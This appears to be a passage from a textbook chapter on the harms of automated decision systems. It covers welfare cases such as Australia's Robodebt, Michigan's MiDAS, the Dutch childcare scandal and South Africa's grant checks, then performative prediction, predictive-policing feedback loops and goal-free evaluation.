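Most people in Bosri and colleagues' survey preferred accuracy to fairness, but an agency that judges its software by money saved or cases closed may achieve neither. Between 2015 and 2019, under a programme the public came to call Robodebt, the Australian government used an unlawful and often wrong calculation to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. Officials told their minister that the programme was a great success.

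### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and by law each fortnight's benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers report pay to the tax office as a total for a longer period, which can be a whole year.

The Department of Human Services (DHS) had compared the two records for years. When the records did not match, an officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required details from the employer. DHS did this for about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

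Robodebt kept the comparison but removed most of the officers' work. A letter told recipients to go online and explain the difference. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. It then raised a debt for any fortnight in which the person had received more benefit than this average implied they were due.

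Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job, earns nothing and claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year without giving dates. Averaging treats her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefit. Under a simplified benefit rule, she can receive A$600 a fortnight and loses 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100:

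benefit = 600 − 0.5 × (income − 100)

She had no income, so she was entitled to the full A$600. For an income of A$1,000, the formula gives A$150. The software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, and a 10% penalty raises the bill to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. If her employer had given the dates of her job, the software would have averaged her pay over only the first 13 fortnights and found no debt.

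Averaging was also a poor way to catch people who had hidden income. Suppose a man is on benefit all year, earns A$2,000 in each of two fortnights and reports neither. He should have received no benefit in those fortnights, so he owes A$1,200. Averaging spreads his A$4,000 over 26 fortnights, about A$154 each, and produces a debt of only A$700, which is one eighth of the honest woman's bill before penalties.

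Income averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many people need benefits because their earnings vary. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission, points out on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

### The work that moved to recipients

DHS planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three past years. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, this would have taken 43 years. The government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Those savings depended on keeping officers' work to a minimum.

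DHS left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Recipients might need payslips from five years earlier to respond, although the DHS website had advised keeping them for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to tell a former employer that they had been on benefits. DHS had the legal power to get the information from employers itself, and its officers had done so before.

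If each review took a recipient five hours, the planned reviews would take 4.3 million hours of unpaid work. The five-hour figure is hypothetical, but DHS did not deduct any of the recipients' time from the savings it reported.

In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. The Royal Commission called this alarming because it implied that 60% of the planned reviews, or about 520,000, would end in debts that were probably inaccurate (quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). DHS went ahead without properly evaluating the pilots.

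Senior officials measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. Their 2016 briefings to the minister reported record numbers of reviews and left out the problems that staff had raised. By these measures, a false debt counted as much as a real one, so the honest woman's A$5,850 was a gain. False debts cost DHS least when people did not dispute them.

### Five years of warnings

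In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which set welfare policy, gave the first warning that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal sent to ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

Staff also warned that the data matching would produce incorrect debts. In January 2017 one of them told a journalist about the problems. According to a summary of her account, officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence recipients had already provided. DHS paused the scheme that month after widespread public criticism. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also began an inquiry that month. In April the Ombudsman found that the scheme complied with the law, and DHS resumed it.

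The Ombudsman had relied on what the departments disclosed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a DSS official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that, while the departments were preparing the 2015 proposal, a DHS official had intentionally misled DSS. It found serious corrupt conduct by both officials and none by the other four people investigated. The Commission did not refer the two for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

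Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Tribunal members rejected averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling dealt with one person's debt, and DHS kept using the same formula for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments tell senior officials about significant rulings, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions.

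The government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone in November 2019, about five years after the DSS lawyers' warning. Its Solicitor-General had advised that aspects of the method were unlawful. The government refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people, an average of almost A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The New Daily (2023) puts the settlement at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. Lawyers reopened the case using evidence from the Royal Commission, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Royal Commission knew of several people who died by suicide after DHS had claimed they owed money, and it found that neither department had reviewed the whole scheme in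 response to these deaths.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Robodebt accused people of owing money. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) also decided that people had committed fraud. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using it in 2013. Two years earlier, *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (Michigan Public, 2011) reported an audit's finding that mistakes and fraud at the agency had cost an estimated $260 million.

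MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), a very good result if success meant finding fraud. But when the state reviewed some of them, it found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) notes that this rate applies to cases the computer decided, so it should not be extended to all 53,633. In a further review of about 28,000 cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 47.5% of those it reviewed in early 2017, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

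One cause was a fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records of the fault obtained by the Detroit Free Press. State auditors also found that the agency had not properly notified the people it accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals. The count of fraud findings did not reflect the missing information, the inadequate notice or the results of appeals.

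Claimants' lawyers, auditors and a member of Congress pressed the state to act. The state made automated fraud findings for less than two years, but correcting them took much longer. It was still reviewing cases in 2017 and did not settle a $20 million class action until 2022.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software played a smaller part in the Dutch scandal. The tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether parents were entitled to it. In a campaign against fraud, it stopped payments to thousands of families and demanded back whole years of benefit, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it also used a risk model to choose which applications staff would check, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In the best-known case, however, officials suspected a childminding agency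 and stopped the benefits of parents who used it, without first establishing that each parent had done something wrong.

The government expected the campaign to recover at least as much money as it cost. By this measure, a repayment was a success even if the parent had made only a minor mistake and had to borrow to pay it. Parents had to prove they had met every condition, and those who asked for their files sometimes received pages almost completely blacked out.

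Parents and their lawyers raised the alarm first, then the National Ombudsman in 2017, and later journalists and two members of parliament. The highest administrative court had long accepted that a parent who could not account for part of the costs might lose the whole benefit. It changed its position in October 2019, five years after the authority stopped the payments in the best-known case. A parliamentary committee condemned the affair in December 2020 and the government resigned the following month, but compensation has taken years longer.

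### South Africa's relief grants

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults under 60 with little or no income. They must apply online, and software then checks their bank accounts and several government databases, including tax, student aid and unemployment insurance records.

The bank check treats any deposit as income, so a loan or money received on someone else's behalf can push an applicant over the monthly limit of R624, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The databases may still list people who have lost a job or left college. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), both sides accepted that these databases were unreliable.

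The government made online applications compulsory in April 2022 and also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, before raising it to R624 later that year. Between March and April, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was 69% in both months, so an official who monitored only that rate would have missed the fall of 5.3 million in approvals. The people who no longer applied had no rejection to appeal. These totals do not separate the effect of online applications from that of the lower limit.

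The National Treasury defended the checks as a way to exclude people who were not entitled to the grant. It later cut the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion. Neither the money saved nor the number of people excluded shows how many of those people were eligible. Research from 2021, which the applicants cited in court, suggested that the checks wrongly rejected about 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. This is a rough estimate, based on officials' comments that the unemployment data were more than a year old.

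Two civil society groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, sued the government in 2023. In January 2025 the High Court ruled that the bank and database checks, the online-only application and a ban on new evidence in appeals were invalid. It also ordered the government to draw up plans to pay approved applicants on time and to raise the grant and the income limit. The government appealed.

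### What an appeal rate can show

In each country, officials treated an incomplete record as proof and left people to disprove it. Disproving it was harder for people who did not know the case against them. Australians who confirmed their annual income online, for instance, got no warning that the software would average it and use it against them. Someone who does not know the reason for a decision cannot tell which evidence would change it, and may not appeal.

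An agency cannot safely conclude from a low number of appeals that its decisions are accurate. The following invented figures illustrate why, assuming that nobody appeals against a correct decision.

| | Accurate agency | Inaccurate agency |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions against people | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 6,000 |
| Share of wrong decisions that people appeal | 90% | 3% |
| Appeals | 180 | 180 |

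Both agencies have an appeal rate of 1.8%. If the tribunal corrects every mistake it sees, all 180 appeals against each agency succeed, so their success rates are also the same. A better test is to investigate a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody appealed, with fresh evidence. In a sample of 100, the first agency would expect to find two mistakes and the second 60.

Robodebt built a similar inference into its procedure by raising a debt when a person did not respond. When the Ombudsman raised concerns again in 2018, officials replied that they used averaging only if a person had not taken the opportunity to provide information. But some letters had gone to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked.

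A high rate of failed appeals can be just as misleading. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the applicants' lawyer in the South African case told the court that people lodge a million appeals a month and lose 99% of them, and called this a "massive red flag". We cannot tell from that rate whether the original decisions were right. People who do not qualify can appeal too. But the rules challenged in the case barred new evidence, and the tribunal checks applicants against databases again, so a mistake in a database can produce the same wrong answer twice.

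### Fraud, consistency and limited staff

Agencies have good reasons to automate. Michigan had lost a great deal of money, and Judge Twala agreed that a grant costing billions of rands carries a huge risk of abuse. The argument was weaker in Australia, where the Royal Commission heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule. Large losses justify checking claims, but they are not evidence that a particular person owes money. False debts also may not save money for long. Australia expected to save A$1.7 billion and later wrote off debts of about the same amount.

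Software also applies one rule to everyone, while officials may treat similar people differently. But an error in the rule then affects everyone in the same position. Robodebt's results were not even consistent. Two people could have identical earnings, yet one who had kept her payslips could show that she owed nothing, while one who had lost them would get a debt.

The shortage of staff is the hardest objection to answer. A lawyer for South Africa's Department of Social Development told the appeal court that the online system reaches 15 million people a month, which its staff could never do. The High Court's order keeps online applications and adds the option of applying at an office, so staff would not have to reach all those people themselves. The state says kiosks in its offices already help people without phones or computers, but the applicants in the case say only some offices have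 them.

The bank checks are harder to replace. The Treasury argues that without them the grant would also go to people who do not need it. The High Court left in place the applicant's declaration and the form's questions about income, but these depend on honest answers. One possible compromise is Australia's older procedure, in which software selects the cases most worth checking and an official obtains evidence before deciding. This would still require enough officials to handle the selected cases, and South Africa's system handles far more people than the 20,000 a year whose files DHS used to review.

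The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. One judge questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). Three months later, the court had still not ruled, about 8 million people were receiving the grant, and the government was waiting for the judgment before replacing it (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

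## How deployment changes decisions, behaviour and later data

Tests on past data compare a model's scores with outcomes under the old process, but outcomes can change once officials act on the scores. For example, a test of Robodebt on old files could not have shown how many Australians would leave its letters unanswered, because nobody had received one yet.

If a court starts sending defendants reminders of their hearings, more of them will probably turn up, and a model trained on earlier records will overestimate their risk of missing a hearing. Raji and colleagues call predictions based on data from before a policy change "zombie predictions".

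### Judges who can point to a recommendation

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013. Court staff used a checklist to score each defendant from 0 to 24 and could tell the judge by phone whether the risk of missing court or being rearrested was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The scores did not change, so a test of their accuracy would have given the same result for both versions of the system.

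Albright compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which received no recommendation, and found that the new policy increased judges' lenient decisions by 50%. Part of this rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, though Albright estimates that they had already done so in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants just below the high-risk threshold.

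Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shields judges from blame. In a simple model, a judge demands money bail if

P(detention) × cost of detention < P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct

The left side is the expected damage to the judge's reputation from demanding money, and the right side is the expected damage from leniency. If the probabilities are 40% and 10%, and the damage is 2 and 10, the expected damage is 0.8 from demanding money and 1 from leniency, so the judge demands money. If the judge can blame the recommendation when something goes wrong, the damage from misconduct might fall from 10 to 7. The expected damage from leniency is then 0.7, so the judge chooses leniency even though their view of the defendant hasn't changed.

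The same mechanism can make officials follow a harsh recommendation against their own judgment. Albright mentions a school therapist who found it hard to imagine letting someone go after software labelled them high risk. Ugale (2026) warns in *Bias in the Loop* that fraud examiners may also rely too heavily on risk scores, but does not measure whether they do.

Kentucky's judges still often overrode the recommendation, which they could do by giving the court officer a reason as short as "flight risk". The state recommended setting no money bail in 90% of cases, but judges had previously done so in only 32%. Even if that share rose by 50%, they would still demand money in about half of the cases where the state advised against it. The state had also chosen to make its advice more lenient than judges' existing habits. It set the cut-off for leniency at a score of 14, whereas Albright calculates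 that a cut-off of 4 would have matched those habits.

A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms using risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. This does not necessarily contradict Albright, who measured whether judges demanded money, not how many people stayed in jail. A defendant who can pay goes free whether or not the judge demands money. Uneven use of the scores also led to the racial gap that followed Kentucky's reform.

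### Sepsis alerts that came too often or too late

Doctors and nurses can also start to ignore software that interrupts them too often. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of a records system used by hundreds of US hospitals, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported an AUC above 0.80, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

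Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model caught 843 of these cases and missed 1,709 (67%). It produced alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, so about seven out of eight patients with alerts did not have sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 843. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

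The study did not measure how staff responded to the alerts, but their response can determine which version of a model is better. In a hypothetical hospital, one setting produces 1,000 alerts, including 100 real cases, and busy nurses check 40% of the alerts. A stricter setting produces 400 alerts, including 70 real cases, and nurses check 80%. The first setting looks better on past data because it detects more cases, but in use, nurses would find about 40 cases with it and about 56 with the stricter one.

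The model's measured accuracy also depends on when it makes its predictions. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients, which found an AUC of 0.87 when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than chance, for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up signs of the doctors' own suspicion, such as tests and treatments. This made it look accurate on old records, but a doctor who has already ordered a blood culture gains little from the warning.

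Epic released a second version in 2022, and it is much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Counting only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis lowered the AUCs only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The burden on staff remains heavy, with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that develops within the next 12 hours. The study was not designed to test whether the alerts save lives.

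Because the model was already in use, its alerts may also have affected the outcomes used to judge it. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. If an alert prompted a doctor to place those orders for a patient with failing organs, the alert would count as a correct prediction. If nobody noticed or treated a patient's sepsis, the model's failure to flag it would not count as a miss. Wong and colleagues consider a large distortion unlikely, since sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels. But all four health systems had previously used alerts from the first version, so we cannot tell from this comparison what the rates would have been without alerts.

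### Highest risk or greatest benefit

Even a perfect prediction of who is in danger may not identify whom to help. Raji and colleagues contrast two rules for choosing people. For a harmful outcome, such as a return to homelessness, they can be written as follows:

- **Targeting by risk** selects a person if E[Y(0) | X] > t, where Y(0) is the outcome without help.
- **Targeting by benefit** selects a person if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t, where Y(1) is the outcome with help, so the difference is how much the help reduces the risk.

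In this invented example, a city has 100 places in a housing support programme and three groups of 100 people who might use them.

| Group | Return to homelessness without support | Return with support | Returns prevented by 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| B | 50% | 20% | 30 |
| C | 20% | 15% | 5 |

Targeting by risk gives every place to group A and prevents 10 returns, while targeting by benefit gives every place to group B and prevents 30. The risk estimates are already exactly right, so a more accurate risk model would not prevent more returns.

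Prediction is enough when people already know what an action will do. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a rain forecast. The effects of support programmes are harder to predict, and many agencies lack the data on similar people with and without help that they would need to estimate the benefit. Risk is easier to estimate, and some people would prioritise those at highest risk even if others would benefit more, because they think the worst-off should come first. Raji and colleagues consider this priority legitimate but want organisations to choose it openly. Many US communities instead adopted a vulnerability score for homeless people, the VI-SPDAT, after the federal government required a formal way to set priorities. Its developers never had the resources to validate it for such wide use.

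The table also suggests options that a targeting model would not reveal. Adding another hundred places would prevent 40 returns instead of 30, and a more intensive programme might do more for group A. However, a benefit model does not guarantee better decisions. Liu and colleagues describe a large trial in which software recommended the employment programme likely to help each jobseeker most, but caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

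### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Scores can change what the next model learns, as well as decisions about the people scored. Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to suggest where police should patrol. Officers then record crimes in the places they visit, and those records go back into the software. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) represent this loop with an urn of coloured balls in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

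One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. The simplest version works like this:

1. Each morning, the officer draws a ball at random, goes to the neighbourhood of that colour and puts the ball back.
2. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in A or λ_B in B.
3. If the officer finds one, they add another ball of the same colour. The neighbourhood they did not visit gets no ball, whatever happened there.

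If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share is equally likely, so the officer could end up spending 90% of their days in one neighbourhood even though the crime rates are equal.

If the rates differ at all, the long-run result is more extreme. Let x be the share of red balls. The probability that the next new ball is red is

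xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, and x at 50%, the formula gives 47.6%, which happens to be A's true share of crime. But as the new balls pull x down towards 47.6%, the officer visits A less often and the formula gives a still lower number. x stops moving only at 0 or 1, and the officer ends up going to B every day. A police chief who judged the software by how many of the recorded crimes occurred where it sent the officer would find it perfect, because nobody records crime anywhere else.

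This result describes the very long run. With such similar crime rates, if the urn started with 100 balls of each colour and kept them all, it would take roughly 18 million recorded crimes in B for A's share to fall to 25%. The drift is much faster when the rates differ more or the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates and giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

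Reports from residents weaken the loop because they do not depend on where the officer goes. If the Oakland model gives reports and patrol records equal weight, the busier area's long-run share under the paper's formula is about 60%, only three percentage points too high. This assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere and that patrols do not affect their reports.

Ensign and colleagues propose to correct this by discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the software ignores 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in B. Red and black balls are then added at rates proportional to x(1 − x)λ_A and x(1 − x)λ_B respectively, so the effect of the patrols cancels out. In simulations, this kept both the urn and PredPol, a commercial policing program, close to the correct shares.

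The remedy corrects for how often police visit a place, but not for how easily they find crime there. If people in A use drugs on the street and people in B use them at home, the corrected software will still send too many patrols to A. The model also leaves out deterrence, which would work against the loop by reducing crime where police patrol most. The evidence comes from simulations, so it shows how such a loop can arise but not how strongly it has affected any real city.

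### Predictions that change what they predict

Long before machine learning, economists debated whether a forecast could stay accurate once people reacted to it. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an influential economic forecast would change the economy and so prove wrong. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a published forecast could still come true. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, and both stay within the same fixed limits, at least one forecast will match the outcome it causes.

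Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this idea to machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge more interest, for instance, which makes the loan harder to repay. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model settings, θ, that give the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model:

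PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is a person's features and outcome, ℓ is the error, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using the model. The performative risk, PR, is therefore the model's error on data that its own use has influenced. A test on past data measures its error on data from before it was used.

The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model on the latest records, which changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process settles down if

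ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes, measured by the least total shift needed to turn the old distribution into the new one. β limits how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the error, and γ is the least sharply the error can curve upward around the best model. Loosely, people must react to the model weakly enough that each retraining makes a smaller correction than the last. Each round then leaves the model at most εβ/γ times as far from its settling point as before. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle.

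Earlier convergence results required the model's influence to be weak. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that suitably restrained retraining can converge even when that influence is very strong, provided that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. The retraining then converges to the direction of that part.

A model may still do harm after retraining has stopped changing it. The following loan example is adapted from a biased-coin example by Perdomo and colleagues. Half of a bank's applicants look risky and would default 60% of the time if everyone paid the same interest. The other half would default 40% of the time. The bank then ties interest to its predictions. As a result, the actual default rate rises 3 percentage points for every 10 points a prediction is above 50%, and falls 3 points for every 10 points it is below.

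| | Predicted default, risky-looking half | Actual default, risky-looking half | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same interest for everyone | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| First model in use | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| After repeated retraining | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Lowest possible error | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

After retraining, the predictions match the outcomes exactly, so the bank sees no reason in its data to change anything. But the model has raised the default rate in the risky-looking half by 4.3 percentage points and lowered it in the other half by the same amount. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares such stable points to echo chambers.

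The last row is worse for the risky-looking applicants. By exaggerating their risk, the bank pushes more of them into default, which makes the two halves easier to tell apart and lowers the average error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish this "steering" from learning, in which a model improves by finding patterns that already exist. An owner who looks only at the error cannot tell whether steering or learning lowered it.

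### How equal approval rates can do harm

Fairness rules can have delayed effects of the same kind. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, published in 2018, Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues modelled what happens to borrowers' credit scores after a loan. If a borrower repays with probability ρ, their expected change in score is

Δ = ρc₊ − (1 − ρ)c₋

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋ is the loss from defaulting. A loan therefore helps people who are likely to repay and hurts those who are not.

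A fairness rule can backfire. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A disadvantaged group has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. The bank starts by approving the applicants who are most likely to repay.

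| Approved in the disadvantaged group | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20 | +7.0 |
| 40 | +9.5 |
| 60 | +1.5 |
| 80 | −6.5 |

If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank will lend only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Without a rule on approval rates, it approves 20 people in the disadvantaged group. A larger group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 have a 90% chance of repaying and 200 have a 40% chance. If a new rule requires equal approval rates, the most profitable way to comply is to approve 80% of both groups, because approving fewer would turn away too many good customers in the larger one. The disadvantaged group's average score then falls by 6.5 points, although it would have risen without the rule, and an audit of approval rates would not detect the fall because the rates are equal.

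The rule can also help. If it had led the bank to approve 40 people, the group would have gained more than under the bank's own policy. Liu, Dean and colleagues proved that requiring equal approval rates, whether among all applicants or only among those who would repay, can help or harm a group, depending on how repayment chances are distributed within it. Their model follows scores for only one step and leaves out what people do with the money, so a fall in score is not the loan's full effect on the borrower. The practical lesson is to estimate the effect of additional approvals before deciding how many to require.

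### People who adapt to the score

People who know how a system evaluates them may change the features it uses. Researchers call this strategic classification. A person will change their features from x to x′ if the expected gain from a better decision outweighs the effort and expense of the change.

A lender might give better scores to people with low credit card balances. One applicant pays off a card, which reduces their debt and makes them more likely to repay a new loan. Another moves the same amount of debt to an account the lender cannot see, and gets the same improvement in score without becoming a safer borrower. Low balances may have predicted repayment well in the old records because borrowers did not yet have a reason to hide debt. A third applicant may be just as reliable but have neither the savings to pay off a card nor another account to move the debt to, and could lose the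 loan to someone who has one of these.

Perdomo and colleagues treat such behaviour as a special case of performative prediction, so their convergence condition applies to it too. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of this research, describes strategic models as starting from what people want, and performative prediction as starting from an assumption about how smoothly the data respond to the model. Performative prediction requires less knowledge of people's motives, but a lender cannot use it alone to tell whether applicants have paid off their debts or hidden them. Much of the evidence is also partly artificial. Perdomo and colleagues' experiment, for example, used real data but simulated how people would respond.

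### The case against deciding by individual predictions

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that these problems are not just faults in particular systems. Their target is any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then makes decisions about that person on the basis of the prediction. Developers usually justify such systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that they fail by these standards, for seven reasons:

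- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, as in the housing example.
- The target variable may differ from what the decision-maker cares about.
- The people a system judges may differ from those in its training data.
- Some of what happens to people is impossible to predict.
- Errors may fall more heavily on some groups.
- People often cannot contest a decision effectively.
- People may change their behaviour to suit the measure.

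Each of these objections has been made before. The argument depends on how regularly they occur together and how hard they are to remove. Wang and colleagues examined eight consequential applications, including tools for criminal justice and child welfare, and found that the objections applied to each. Better engineering may help with one problem, such as unequal error rates, but leave the others unresolved. The researchers conclude that developers should have to answer the objections before deployment, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards.

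The main reply is that human decisions may be worse. Judges and caseworkers also predict people's futures, often with less data and no record of their errors. Albright cites a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, which estimated that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could reduce the jail population by 42% with no increase in crime. If that is right, refusing to use algorithmic predictions would keep many people in jail unnecessarily.

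However, the 42% estimate compares judges working without an algorithm to an algorithm deciding alone. Albright points out that this is often the wrong comparison for policy, because humans usually keep the final say. Kentucky and Virginia gave judges an algorithm but left the final say with them, and incarceration changed little. The estimate does show that judges' predictions could be improved, but a court would have to change how judges decide to get the benefit.

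Some of the seven objections also apply to human decision-makers, who can misjudge who would benefit from help and treat groups unequally. Others depend on how an organisation uses its software. For example, a person can explain an unusual circumstance to a caseworker, but a model uses only the inputs its designers gave it.

Results from education suggest that the support students receive along with a prediction matters as much as the prediction. Liu and colleagues report that a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a randomised trial, while a study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out found weak or no effects. The Georgia programme combined predictions with advice to students, so its success does not show how much the predictions contributed.

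## Goal-free evaluation and hazard analysis

Many of the side effects in the earlier cases came to light only because journalists, lawyers or outside researchers looked for them once a system was in use. Evaluators and engineers have developed more systematic ways to search. Michael Scriven proposed goal-free evaluation in 1972, which starts with a programme's effects on people. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, begins by identifying what people could lose.

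### Evaluators who avoid the goals

Scriven took the idea from product testing. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, tests washing machines without asking the manufacturers what they were trying to achieve. Evaluators of public programmes reacted with disbelief to the idea of doing the same in their own field, as Youker (2024) recounts in *Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation*.

The main argument for goal-free evaluation is that people who know a programme's goals tend to look for the effects it was meant to have. Scriven compared the evaluator to a drug tester, who has to watch for side effects anywhere in the body, not only in the organ the drug treats. Not knowing the goals also protects the evaluator's independence, because it is harder to please a client without knowing what the client hopes to hear. It also avoids arguments about whose goals count, or what to do when the goals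 change halfway through.

Youker and Ingraham (2013), in *Goal-Free Evaluation*, set two requirements. The evaluator must come from outside the programme, and someone else must act as a screener, who removes any mention of goals from documents and messages before the evaluator sees them. The evaluator then works through four steps:

1. Identify effects worth examining, without reference to the goals.
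2. Find out what happened.
3. Decide whether the programme could have caused it.
4. Judge how good or bad each effect is.

Beginners often find the first step unnerving because they have no list of outcomes to measure. Youker and Ingraham advise them to start by describing the programme from its activities and records. Once beginners know what it does and whom it serves, they usually begin to see what to measure. Youker and Ingraham list one case in which a goal-free evaluation of a programme for new farmers found a benefit that was not one of its goals but was large enough to justify continuing the programme.

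### Endless effects, hidden goals and accountability

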